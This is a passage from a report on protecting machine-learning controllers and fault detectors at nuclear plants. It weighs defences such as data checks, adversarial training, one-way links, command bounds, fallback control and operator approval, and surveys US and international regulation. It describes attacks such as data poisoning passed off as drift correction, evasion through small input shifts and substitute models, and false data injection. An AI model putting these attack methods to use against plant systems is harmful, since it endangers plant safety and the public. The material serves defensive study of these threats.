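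The researchers also chose their attacks in advance, whereas a capable attacker might test many versions against a copy of the detector. Studies in water treatment, electricity and other industries have found that small, deliberate changes to the data can hide an attack from a machine-learning detector, and that training the detector on data altered this way restores some of its lost accuracy.

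## Protective measures and the evidence for each

A detector's alarm protects a plant only if someone can act on it, and some attacks raise no alarm. Other measures keep out false data and altered models, or limit what a wrong model can do. Spirito and Lamb end their report with a list of recommended measures of this kind, and Yockey recommends similar ones in conference slides. Neither list includes test results, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

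### Checking the training data

A provenance record shows where each item of training data came from and who has changed it. Software can calculate a short fingerprint of a data set, called a hash, when engineers approve it, and recalculate the hash before each training run. If anyone has changed even one number, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. This check detects poisoning of stored records, provided the attacker cannot also replace the approved hash.

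Fingerprints do not help if the records were false when engineers approved them. An engineer may have entered a wrong label, or the plant may have stored false live measurements in its operating history. Spirito and Lamb therefore also recommend comparing retraining data with expected patterns.

A simple comparison would probably have stopped the poisoning attack on their test bed, which replaced a changing feedwater flow with a constant. The simulated reactor ran at 70% power for a quarter of the recording and at full power for the rest. If flow roughly follows power, its standard deviation should be:

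√(0.75 × 0.25) × 30% ≈ 13% of full-power flow

It was zero in the altered records. The false feedwater flow would also have exceeded the steam flow by about 30 percentage points whenever the reactor ran at reduced power. An attacker could pass these two checks by altering both flows consistently, but would then have to change more records without creating contradictions elsewhere.

Spirito and Lamb also suggest finding unusual records and setting them aside. This could remove the records a fault detector needs to learn from. Only about 1.7% of their training data came from the simulated valve fault, so a filter that discarded the most unusual 2% might have removed every example of it. A person who knows the plant should review unusual records before anyone removes them.

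### Comparing models and approving retraining

Yockey recommends keeping copies of the saved model and comparing them between training sessions. While no training takes place, the file should not change at all, so any difference suggests model tampering. Retraining may legitimately change every parameter, and engineers then have to compare what the models do. They can run both versions on n protected reference records and calculate the average change in output:

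Δ = (1/n) × Σ |h_new(x) − h_old(x)|

Almost any sensible limit on Δ would have caught the test bed's poisoned forecasters, as long as the reference records included a change of power. Gradual poisoning is harder to catch. If the limit allows each retraining to increase the model's error by 5%, ten retrainings can increase it by 63% without breaking the limit. Comparing each new model with the first approved version as well as the latest one would reveal the cumulative increase.

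The first version also becomes a worse standard as the plant ages. Theos and colleagues learned from building Purdue's digital twin that models become unreliable when the reactor moves beyond the conditions in their training data, and that staff have to reassess and sometimes retrain them. Engineers therefore need to add new reference records from time to time and verify them independently of the system that supplies the training data. Testing against even a good reference set will probably not reveal a backdoor.

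Offline backups make recovery possible after poisoning or tampering. Spirito and Lamb propose storing the training data and settings as well as the model's parameters. At least one backup also needs to predate the attack. If a plant keeps weekly copies for 12 weeks and discovers an attack 20 weeks after it began, every copy may contain the corruption. Keeping one permanent copy from each formal approval would avoid this at little cost.

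Retraining needs approval because an attacker could pass off a malicious change as a routine correction for drift, as in Spirito and Lamb's scenario. Before approving it, someone not doing the retraining could confirm that the model has really drifted, that the data match their approved fingerprint and that the new version passes the reference tests. Yockey also recommends preventing changes to the control system's files during training. These rules take staff time and delay useful updates, and nobody appears to have published a test of them on a nuclear system.

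### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* addresses evasion attacks. Developers generate slightly altered inputs that the model gets wrong, give them their correct labels and include them in training. If ℓ measures the error on one example, the model learns to minimise:

ℓ(h_θ(x), y) + λ × ℓ(h_θ(x′), y)

Here y is the correct label, x′ is the altered version of x, and λ sets how much weight the altered examples get. For a worn feedwater pump, x′ might contain slightly shifted flow readings that make the model report normal operation. The developers keep the label "feedwater pump degradation" for x′, so the model learns to ignore the shift.

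*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and four others on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare fault detectors. The data cover 28 types of fault, with 100 simulated runs of each and 52 sensor values at every time step. Three neural networks of different designs took 32 time steps of data as input and identified the fault. Without an attack, they were right 89% to 91% of the time.

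The researchers used six attacks. One added random noise, and four used full knowledge of the model to find damaging changes. The sixth trained a substitute model on the target's inputs and outputs, then attacked the target with inputs that fooled the substitute. Each attack could shift every input value, but only by a set fraction of that measurement's standard deviation.

Five deliberate attacks, each limited to shifting inputs by 3% of a standard deviation, reduced one network's accuracy from 90% to between 47% and 52%. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 83%. A robustness test that only adds noise can therefore make a fragile model look sound. If a model passes 3,000 random tests, its true failure rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 0.1%, but the tests provide little information about inputs that an attacker has chosen.

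The five defences were:

- adversarial training, here with attacks of many sizes;
- an autoencoder that tries to remove the attack from the readings before diagnosis;
- rounding each reading to one of 32 values;
- gradient regularisation, which penalises a model during training if small input changes greatly affect its error;
- distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first.

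Pozdnyakov and colleagues also combined a narrower form of adversarial training with finer rounding. This table gives the same network's accuracy when attacks could shift readings by up to 15% of a standard deviation:

| Defence | No attack | Least damaging attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 75% | 66% |
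| Rounding | 82% | 82% | 39% |
| Gradient regularisation | about 79% | 78% | 22% |
| Distillation | about 91% | 87% | 32% |
| Combination | 89% | 81% | 48% |

For gradient regularisation and distillation, the "no attack" column gives accuracy under very slight random noise, the nearest published figure.

The last column matters most because attackers can choose their method. Distillation had the best result against one attack and one of the worst against another. It hides the information that some attacks use to find damaging changes, but other attacks can still easily fool the model. One of them used a substitute model, so keeping the distilled model's parameters secret would not have protected it. The combination kept accuracy at 74% or more against every attack except one, which cut it to 48%. That attack takes the one-step attack used in the combination's training and repeats it in several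 smaller steps.

Adversarial training was the most consistent defence, but it reduced accuracy in ordinary operation by 13 percentage points. Training only on one-step attacks of a single size kept accuracy at the original 90% but did not protect the model against larger or smaller attacks. Adversarial training may reduce accuracy partly because real faults also begin with small changes, so a model trained to ignore small shifts may miss the first signs of a worn pump.

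Whether the protection is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a plant suffers one four-hour attack a year, or 0.046% of the time, and the attacker uses the most damaging method. Adversarial training raises accuracy by 44 points during the attack and lowers it by 13 points for the rest of the year. For the exchange to break even, a mistake during the attack would have to cost about 650 times as much as an ordinary one:

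0.13 / (0.44 × 0.00046) ≈ 650

The combination gains only 17 points during the attack but loses only 1 point otherwise, so it breaks even at a ratio of roughly 130. A plant might reasonably choose it despite its weaker result against the worst attack. The choice also depends on which mistakes the model makes, because confusing two faults may do much less harm than reporting a fault as normal operation.

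Rounding also destroys the small variations in a signal that some of Purdue's detection methods rely on. A plant could avoid this conflict by giving the unrounded readings to the detector and the rounded ones to the diagnosis model.

The benchmark is useful evidence about fault diagnosis, but its percentages do not apply to a reactor. The attacker in the benchmark could alter all 1,664 numbers in an input, far more than in most of the nuclear scenarios. Adversarial training also offers little protection against false data injection, which can mislead even a perfect model.

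### Separate networks and one-way links

An intruder must gain access to a network before falsifying or replaying its measurements, as Vasili and colleagues point out for Purdue's reactor. Separating the control network from office networks and the internet makes access harder. In Yockey's scenario, the reactor has no connection to unsecured networks, so the attacker has to enter the plant. Separation worked at Kudankulam, but elsewhere malware reached computers that their owners thought were isolated.

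A *one-way link*, or data diode, lets a plant send measurements to outside engineers or digital twins without opening a path back. In a common design, the plant's side has a light source but no light detector, and the other side has a detector but no source. An outside intruder therefore cannot send commands through the link, whatever software or passwords they have. The link also cannot carry requests to resend lost data, so some gaps in the record may be permanent.

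Purdue's reactor uses a one-way link. Theos and colleagues kept their digital twin synchronised with the reactor over a full cycle of operation, which is good evidence that one-way links are practical for monitoring but does not test how well the link resists an attack. The twin sends commands only to a separate test rig, but these commands can still affect the reactor because the rig's small auxiliary rod slightly changes the number of neutrons in the core.

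The link also does not guarantee that people outside see true measurements. In Purdue's arrangement for cybersecurity tests, false data enter at a monitoring station in a separate building, so the remote display can be wrong while the reactor's own readings remain correct. If a remote operator then telephones the plant with an instruction based on that display, the false data have influenced the reactor even though no command crossed the link.

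Maintenance gives attackers a more direct way in. A supplier may use the plant's measurements to train a model outside, but the one-way link only carries data out, so a technician has to bring the new model in and install it. If the supplier's data were false, the technician installs a poisoned model while following every rule. The link does not protect against this because the model does not pass through it.

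In the fictional plant of Spirito and colleagues, the supplier delivers new strategies every quarter, which makes 240 deliveries in 60 years. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of containing a corruption that the plant's checks miss. The chance of installing at least one is:

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

If several reactors use the same supplier, one compromised delivery could affect them all. Installing an update at one reactor first would reduce this risk, although a backdoor might stay hidden throughout the trial.

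Read-only access, a weaker form of isolation, lets software read a database without changing it, so a fault in a learned component cannot corrupt its own training records. Restricting one account does not block other routes to the data. The test bed's control system had only read access to its training database, and the researchers still poisoned the records. Spirito and Lamb recommend multi-factor authentication for the systems that manage training and live data, which would make a stolen password less useful.

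### Authenticated measurements

Authentication protects measurements on their way to the learned component. The sender and receiver share a secret key k. The sender uses it to calculate a short tag from the measurement x and a counter n that increases with each message:

tag = MAC_k(x, n)

The receiver repeats the calculation. The tags will not match if someone has changed x without knowing the key, and the counter will be too low if someone resends an old message. Authentication therefore addresses false data injection and replay attacks on the communication link. This check would have rejected the test bed's false valve position because it entered between the industrial controller and the control system.

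Message authentication does not detect a reading that was false before the sender calculated its authentication tag, so a miscalibrated sensor or a compromised controller can send a false measurement with a valid tag. Much existing equipment also sends simple electrical signals and cannot calculate tags, so a plant may be able to protect only part of the signal path.

Encryption alone does not prevent an attacker from altering a reading. With a *one-time pad*, the sender combines each bit of the reading with a random secret bit, so an outsider learns nothing about the reading from the encrypted message. But anyone who flips a bit of the encrypted message also flips the same bit of the decrypted reading, and can do this without knowing what the reading is.

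Theos and colleagues report how much delay secure communication added at Purdue's reactor. Fetching keys and encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average. The reactor's data cycle lasts one second, which left about 610 milliseconds for everything else. The models that estimated reactor power and the state of the chain reaction stayed within that time, but the detailed three-dimensional display sometimes exceeded it. The display can update less often without delaying the models.

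The same delay would be a serious problem in the Georgia Tech and Idaho test bed, which reads new measurements every 50 milliseconds, because nearly eight new sets would arrive before the first was ready. Purdue's figure includes an experimental system for distributing keys, so simpler authentication might be much faster. Purdue's measurements cover only the delay added by one secure system, not how many attacks it would stop.

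### Protection, bounds and fallback

The measures so far try to prevent a model from being wrong. A plant can also restrict what happens when it is.

An independent protection system is the most important restriction, because it trips the reactor at fixed limits whatever the learned component recommends. Spirito and Lamb count on such equipment but did not test it against their attacks, so the evidence for it comes from long engineering practice rather than a cyber experiment. The protection system should contain no learned parts, because they would prevent engineers from checking its response against written rules. It also needs measurements that an attacker cannot falsify through the control system.

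A trip still stops electricity generation, so it helps to limit wrong actions before they cause one. Conventional software can check each command and reject any that moves equipment too far or too fast. As an invented example, suppose the water level in a steam generator is 44% and the high-level trip is at 74%. For every percentage point that the feedwater valve is too far open, the level rises by 0.02 points per second.

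| Largest permitted valve error | Rise in level | Time to reach the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 1 point per second | 30 seconds |
| 5 points | 0.1 points per second | 5 minutes |

The tighter bound gives staff or other software ten times as long to intervene, but it does not prevent the trip if the model stays wrong. It may also make the controller respond too slowly when the plant needs a large correction. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting the bounds vary with reactor power, using rules that do not come from the learned model. The weak auxiliary rod at Purdue is a physical bound, because no command can make it change the reactor's power more than its design allows.

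The extra time also allows a fallback to a conventional controller. Spirito and Lamb recommend software that detects unexpected behaviour and returns the plant to a safe state. If the conventional controller needs 60 seconds to stop a rise in level, it must take over at least 6 points below the trip in the slower case. In the faster case it would need 60 points, twice the distance to the trip, so fallback alone would come too late.

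Falling back to a conventional controller addresses poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model tampering, because that controller does not use the machine-learning model. It is much less useful against false data injection. The three-input Westinghouse controller would also respond to a false water level, though in a way engineers can predict. The plant therefore needs either a trusted measurement for the fallback controller or a safe action that does not depend on the suspect measurement.

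### Controlling a reactor through communication failures

A network fault or an attacker can also block a controller's measurements altogether. Dahm, Vasili and other researchers at Purdue published a method for this situation in 2026 that combines *model predictive control* with a way of estimating the reactor's current state. Theos and colleagues include this method in their digital twin.

At each step, the controller uses a simplified physical model to predict the effect of possible rod movements over a short period. It chooses the movements that bring power closest to the target while keeping the reactor's power, its rate of change, and the rod's effect on the chain reaction within limits. Such controllers normally carry out only the first movement, then repeat the calculation with new measurements.

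When data stop arriving, the twin's Kalman filter continues from the last known state, using its prediction as the new estimate until measurements return. It can also supply these estimates to an ordinary controller. Published plots show both the ordinary controller and the predictive one during a change of power target with bursts of missing data.

The estimates become less certain the longer the gap lasts. In a simple invented case, each second without data adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. After 100 seconds, the total uncertainty is:

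√100 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

A sensible design would therefore move more cautiously as the gap continues and eventually hold the plant steady or shut it down.

This work is the closest nuclear evidence for fallback under a degraded network, but missing data are easier to handle than false data. The controller can detect that a measurement has not arrived, but the estimator will use a false measurement that arrives on time. The limits inside the calculation can then fail as well. If the power reading is 10 points too low and the limit is 70%, the controller may raise the true power to 80% while its prediction stays within the limit. A separate check on the rod's movement would avoid this error because it does not depend on the power reading.

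A plant could combine the method with detection by treating any suspect reading as missing. The controller would continue from its estimate while staff investigated. But if the detector were prone to false alarms, an attacker could exploit them to deprive the controller of good data. A slow attack might also corrupt the estimate before the first alarm.

### Human approval

Requiring operator approval can stop a wrong recommendation, whatever caused it. Operators may know things that are missing from the model's data, such as that a technician is working on a pump. They can also check a recommendation against separate instruments or call someone near the equipment.

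Some plant decisions are slow enough for operators to review a system's recommendations before acting on them. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) describes a system that recommends strategies to the operators of a pressurised water reactor during load-following. The plant balances the reactor's power with the turbine's by moving control rods and changing the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, in the coolant. The system plans these changes over a long period, so operators should have time to question a strange strategy.

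Purdue's digital twin also recommends actions to its operator and shows their expected consequences. The operator can then apply an action to the separate test rig. Neither system provides evidence of how often operators would reject a recommendation produced by an attack.

The main objection to having operators check each recommendation is that advanced reactors may have too few people, and some events may happen too quickly. Suppose one operator supervises ten reactors, each of which produces three recommendations an hour. If a proper check takes four minutes, checking an hour's recommendations takes two hours. The operator will have to approve recommendations with less care, leave some waiting or ask for fewer. Spirito and colleagues describe a fictional plant in which software replaces the operators completely.

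Operator approval can also come too late. The valve fault in the Georgia Tech and Idaho experiment lasted 32 seconds, so an operator who took a minute to understand the recommended response would approve it after the valve had moved back.

Operators also depend on software to select what they see. Theos and colleagues cite an estimate that people process only about 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, reading one yes-or-no fact about each of the reactor's 2,000 signals would take more than three minutes, so operators need summaries. Corrupted software may produce a convincing but false summary. If the operator and the model rely on the same false measurements, the operator's approval adds very little protection.

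People also tend to check a system less carefully after it has been right hundreds of times. Occasional drills with deliberately wrong recommendations could counter this, and would measure how many of the errors operators catch.

Human approval makes most sense for slow decisions with large consequences, such as a new operating strategy or a retrained model. Fast corrections are better left to conventional control within fixed bounds. Designers must also decide what the system does if the operator doesn't respond. If it carried out the recommendation after a delay, the change could take effect without review just because the operator was busy. Holding the current state is usually safer, unless the plant is already moving towards a limit.

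### Techniques that protect secrecy

Spirito and Lamb recommend three privacy techniques against attacks that extract information: differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation. They do not report testing any of these techniques on a reactor model.

*Differential privacy* adds carefully chosen randomness so that one record has little effect on a published result. If data sets D and D′ differ in one record, then for any set of possible results S:

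P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

M is the randomised procedure, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The added randomness usually makes the result less accurate, which would be hard to justify in a model that controls a valve.

The definition also fits plant data poorly. The test bed's seven-hour recording contains about half a million readings of each variable. Hiding the influence of one reading does not hide how the reactor operated that day. Engineers would have to protect much longer sections of the record, which would require more noise.

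Differential privacy can give some protection against poisoning because it limits each record's effect. With ε = 0.1, changing ten records can alter the probability of a result by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. For 1,000 records the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give any practical protection. The attack on the test bed changed one variable throughout the training data, so this technique would not have stopped it.

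*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. A plant could send encrypted measurements to a cloud service, receive an encrypted forecast and decrypt it on site. This would keep confidential operating data hidden from the service, but calculating with encrypted data is usually much slower than ordinary calculation. A false measurement would still produce a wrong forecast, even if the encryption worked correctly, and the service could not easily detect an implausible measurement because it could not read it.

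*Secure multi-party computation* lets several organisations compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three operators have had 4, 7 and 2 pump failures. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to the original, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each operator then adds the parts it holds and publishes the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 13, the total number of failures, without revealing any operator's own number.

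Operators could use advanced forms of joint computation on secret data to train a shared fault classifier, which would be valuable because records of real failures are scarce. But false inputs are hard to trace. If several operators add up secret numbers and one enters 40 instead of 4, the total rises from 13 to 49 and the others cannot see who supplied the false number. Secret training data are also harder to check for poisoning. The participants need network connections to one another, which weakens isolation unless they do this work on systems separate from the plant.

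Secrecy has some value for safety. The test-bed researchers studied the training data before deciding which variable to alter, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues needed the target's inputs and outputs to build their substitute model. Ordinary encryption of stored files and strict limits on who can read or query a model would make both steps harder, at much lower cost.

The plant's main concern is integrity, meaning that its measurements, data and models are correct. Poisoning, false data injection and model tampering all cause harm by changing these. Spirito and Lamb assume an attacker who already fully understands the control system, so further secrecy would do little in their scenario. The three techniques are reasonable for sharing data with other companies, but a plant with a limited budget should pay for data checks, authentication and bounds first.

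### The measures compared

In the table, evidence is "strong" if it comes from long engineering practice, "moderate" if it comes from relevant tests or use on real equipment but has important gaps, and "weak" if it is mainly expert recommendation or reasoning.

| Measure | Attack addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and checks of training data | Data poisoning | Weak; simple checks would probably have caught the test-bed attack |
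| Comparing stored models | Model tampering, crude poisoning | Weak; no published nuclear test |
| Offline backups | Recovery from poisoning and tampering | Weak for learned components, though backups are routine for other software |
| Approval of retraining | Poisoning disguised as maintenance | Weak; recommendation only |
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Moderate on a simulated chemical plant; none on a reactor |
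| Separate networks and one-way links | Commands and intrusion from outside | Moderate; a one-way link works at Purdue, but separation has failed elsewhere |
| Authenticated measurements | False data injection and replay on the link | Weak for protection; Purdue measured the delay from secure communication |
| Independent protection system | Any wrong action that pushes the plant past a trip limit | Strong for accidental faults; not tested against the test-bed attacks |
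| Bounds on commands | Any attack that causes a wrong command | Weak; Purdue's controller uses limits, but without a published attack test |
| Fallback to conventional control | Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model tampering | Weak to moderate; Purdue studied missing data, which is an easier problem |
| Operator approval | Wrong recommendations that develop slowly | Weak; advisory systems exist, but without published rejection rates for attacks |
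| Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation | Extraction and inference | Weak for nuclear use; little protection of integrity |

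## What regulators and official guidance require

In the United States, the binding cybersecurity rules do not mention machine learning, but they apply to a machine-learning component if it serves a protected function, as they would to any other software. The official documents that discuss AI are only advisory.

| Text | Legal force | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Binds existing US plants | In force since 2009 |
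| Regulatory Guide 5.71 | Advice on meeting 73.54 | Revision 1 dates from 2023; the NRC has proposed a shorter version |
| 10 CFR 73.110 | Binds plants licensed under Part 53 that choose it | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Regulatory Guide 5.96 | Advice on meeting 73.110 | Issued in March 2026; the NRC has drafted a revision |
| NRC security proposal of June 2026 | None yet | Apparently still a proposal |
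| IAEA computer-security guidance | Advice to states | Current |
| US, UK and Canadian paper on AI | Advice | Published in September 2024 |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and partners | Advice | Published in December 2025 |

"10 CFR" is Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the NRC's rules.

### The rule for existing US plants

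The NRC adopted 10 CFR 73.54 in 2009 and last amended it in 2015. The eCFR text, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires an operator to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber-attacks, up to the design-basis threat. The requirement covers computers and networks associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, as well as supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions.

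Operators have to prevent attacks from damaging the integrity or confidentiality of data and software, blocking access, or disturbing how equipment works. This wording covers most attacks on machine-learning components. Data poisoning and false data injection damage the integrity of data, model tampering damages the integrity of software, and model extraction breaches confidentiality.

Whether the rule applies depends on what a component does. It would probably cover a model that moves a feedwater valve, but not a document assistant that drafts permit papers. Although feedwater equipment belongs to the *balance of plant*, the equipment outside the reactor system that helps turn its heat into electricity, the NRC decided in 2010 that the rule covers such equipment if it has a connection to radiological health and safety.

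A fault detector that only gives advice is harder to classify. It looks like supporting equipment if operators rely on it to decide when to start a standby pump, but they could reasonably argue that it isn't if it only helps them plan maintenance.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's US trade association, petitioned in 2014 to narrow the rule's scope, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) denied the petition.

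Each operator writes a cybersecurity plan for the NRC to approve. The plan must explain how the plant will detect attacks, respond to them and recover. The operator must also train staff and contractors, and evaluate changes to protected equipment before making them. Because the NRC's rule sets these goals without prescribing methods, it still applies now that plants are considering machine learning, but it does not explain how to check a neural network.

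### Five security levels

Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes the methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the current revision, which refers to newer industry guidance. Operators can also follow an approved industry document, NEI 08-09, or propose their own method. But once an operator writes a guide's controls into its approved plan, it must carry them out.

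Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, an outside summary of the rule, describes the guide's layered defence as having five levels. Level 0 is the public internet, and level 4 holds the systems most important to safety and security. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. The one-way links described earlier enforce this restriction.

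A fault detector fits this scheme easily if it receives measurements from level 4 and shows its results to an engineer at level 3. An autonomous control system has to send commands to equipment at level 4, so it must also run at that level, under the same protection as the equipment.

Security levels protect a model in operation much better than they protect its training. Training needs long records and powerful computers, which a plant is likely to keep at a lower level or leave to a vendor. Someone then has to carry the trained parameters inwards, against the permitted flow of data.

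### The alternative for advanced reactors

Part 53, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing framework for advanced reactors, is final and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10*. A plant licensed under Part 53 may follow either section 73.54 or the newer section 73.110, whose three-tier analysis was covered earlier with the threat assessments.

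The newer rule requires "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance". The operator must first identify the digital assets whose compromise could lead to an excessive radioactive release or disable physical security. According to the eCFR text, the operator must evaluate changes in advance only for those assets.

If a reactor's passive cooling keeps any release below the limits whatever its feedwater controller does, the operator could retrain a machine-learning controller without a cybersecurity evaluation under 73.110. But if the same plant used machine learning to recognise intruders on its cameras, a change to that model would need an evaluation. Exempting the controller makes sense for public safety, since a wrong valve position could harm nobody outside the plant. It could still shut the plant down, however, and the owner might lose a month of electricity sales.

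Existing plants may have a similar gap, because the definition of adverse impact described earlier comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71. An attack that only tripped the reactor might not count as having an adverse impact under either guide.

Some advanced reactors will leave the factory with fuel already loaded. Their manufacturers must protect the digital assets needed to maintain physical security, monitor radiation and prevent an accidental chain reaction. These duties do not clearly extend to a factory computer that trains the reactor's control software, although every reactor of that design might run that software.

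### What the NRC proposed in June 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) responded with, among other things, a proposal to change its security rules. It would make three main changes to cybersecurity:

- Regulatory Guide 5.71 would lose about 19% of its controls, and operators could take credit for good practices they already follow.
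- Plants would report cyber events through the ordinary safety and security channels, and the separate reporting requirements would disappear.
- New applicants under the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, could choose 73.110.

The first change is meant to shift attention from general "cybersecurity hygiene" to safety and security. Its effect on machine-learning components depends on which controls it removes. For example, limiting who may edit a database is one of the few defences against data poisoning, though it can look like general hygiene.

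The proposal would remove the separate cyber reporting rule, which appears unnecessary because no operator has ever used it, while operators have used the other channels. Without it, a cyber cause may be harder to find among ordinary equipment reports. The affected function would also determine the reporting channel, so an operator who discovered a poisoned model before it had affected any function might not know where to report it, or whether to.

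The third change, which could matter most, would extend the method in Regulatory Guide 5.96 to Part 50 plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes this in *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a draft revision of the guide. With the extension, more designers could argue at the first tier that no attack on their control software would cause a large release.

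The proposal would also require designers under Parts 50 and 52 to consider safety and security together from the start, as Part 53 already does. For learned controllers, this may matter more than any of the deleted controls, because a designer who considers malicious commands early can add a physical limit, such as the rupture disc in Hahn's simulation.

Comments on the security proposal closed on 27 July 2026. The president's order called for final rules within 18 months, by 23 November, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so the security proposal was evidently still pending then.

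### Official advice on AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began checking its rules for gaps in June 2023. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Texas, wrote the resulting report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The report, released in October 2024, covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives as the agency's position the report's conclusion that the framework is "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas may need clarification or more guidance.

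The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order introduced the term in September 2026, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is replacing "artificial intelligence" with it in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says both names refer to the same technologies, so the new name does not change what operators have to do.

The NRC's 2023 AI plan sets out four levels of autonomy, but the agency has published no specific requirement on autonomy. Software informs or assists a human decision-maker at the first two levels, decides under human supervision at the third, and acts alone at the fourth. The NRC expected systems at the higher levels to need closer scrutiny. The fictional reactor described by Spirito and colleagues, where software has replaced the operators, would be at the fourth level.

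The regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* on 5 September 2024. The paper sets out principles but creates no duties. The regulators advise developers to consider both how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. A detector that sends a technician to look at a pump could therefore justify lighter treatment than one that stops the pump itself, even if both used the same model.

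A later project with the French regulator and GRS, a German nuclear safety research organisation, aims to put such principles into practice, but it deals with software that reads text. The US contribution sorts and analyses reports of events at plants. The method may help regulators use AI themselves, but it will not give operators a way to test a model that controls a valve.

The IAEA's technical guidance on computer security at nuclear facilities, revised in 2021, also uses graded levels, but level 1 is the strictest, the reverse of the NRC's numbering. The level depends on a system's function, so a learned controller should get the same protection as a conventional controller doing the same job. States decide whether to make the guidance binding. The IAEA's coordinated research on the security of AI may eventually produce more specific methods.

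*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published with agencies from several other countries, addresses learned components in industrial equipment more directly than the other texts here. It advises operators to understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether a given use justifies them, govern and test the system, maintain human oversight, and ensure that the system can fail safely. It also covers vendors and the operating data that models learn from. The guidance is written for critical infrastructure in general and is not binding on nuclear operators.

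### Retraining a fault detector during an outage

Suppose an existing US plant has shut down to refuel. Its feedwater fault detector, an autoencoder, has become less accurate as the pumps have aged. A contractor copies 18 months of measurements to a vendor's computer, retrains the model there and brings the new parameters back to the plant. Assume the detector can start a standby pump, so 10 CFR 73.54 applies to it.

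| Item | Does 73.54 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Training records in the plant's database | Probably, as data or as part of a supporting system |
| The copy on the vendor's computer | Unclear |
| The new parameters | Probably, as a modification |
| The vendor's computer | Not by name; the operator has to control it through its plan and its contracts |

10 CFR 73.54 requires the operator to protect the integrity of data in protected systems. If the training database is a protected system, the operator must prevent attacks that alter its stored records. The rule is less helpful if the records were false when the plant stored them, because it doesn't require anyone to check training records against maintenance logs or the laws of physics.

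The rule leaves unclear whether new parameters count as a modification. They can change every output of the detector, so the natural reading is that the operator must evaluate them before installation. But a plant might treat retraining as routine calibration, like adjusting an instrument that has drifted, and skip the evaluation. The attacker in Spirito and Lamb's scenario relies on the same ambiguity, presenting a malicious retraining as a correction for drift.

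Even an operator who accepts the duty has to guess how much evaluation is enough. One plant might run the old and new models on protected reference records and investigate every large difference. Another might scan the file for malware and confirm that it came from the vendor. Both could claim to have evaluated the change, but only the first would have much chance of catching the test bed's poisoned forecaster, and neither would be likely to find a backdoor.

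A safety review might not catch the problem either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles safety and cybersecurity separately. Its staff review the design of a digital upgrade against safety requirements, and inspectors later check how the operator runs its cybersecurity programme. Under 10 CFR 50.59, operators can make many changes without prior NRC approval, so a retrained model could enter service before anyone at the NRC had seen it. Inspectors might later find a complete set of signatures but no test of what the model had learned.

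The rule is hardest to apply to the vendor's computer. It binds the plant's operator, who holds the licence. It requires training for "appropriate facility personnel, including contractors", which fits the person who carries the parameters into the plant better than a data scientist who never visits. The computer could count as supporting equipment, because compromising it would compromise the detector, but a narrower reading would treat it as just a supplier's property. The operator can resolve the doubt by contract, for example by requiring the vendor to keep a record of the training data and allow inspections. CISA's guidance supports such terms, but the vendor has no duty to follow it unless the contract says so.

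The record-keeping rules also have a gap. The operator must keep the records needed to show compliance, including superseded parts of those records for at least three years. These records clearly include a written evaluation of the change, but it's less clear that they include the old parameters or a copy of the training data, which investigators would need to find out what went wrong. If the plant retrains the model at every refuelling, 18 months apart, three years covers only two more retrainings. Poisoned training data could remain in the database for much longer and corrupt every new version.

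At a Part 53 plant that had chosen 73.110, none of these duties would apply to the retraining if the operator's analysis had shown that the detector could not contribute to either of the two consequences.

### Whether learned systems need rules of their own

The NRC is the main defender of the view that technology-neutral rules are enough. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, is quoted saying that its regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence". He also said that the NRC was looking at more specific requirements.

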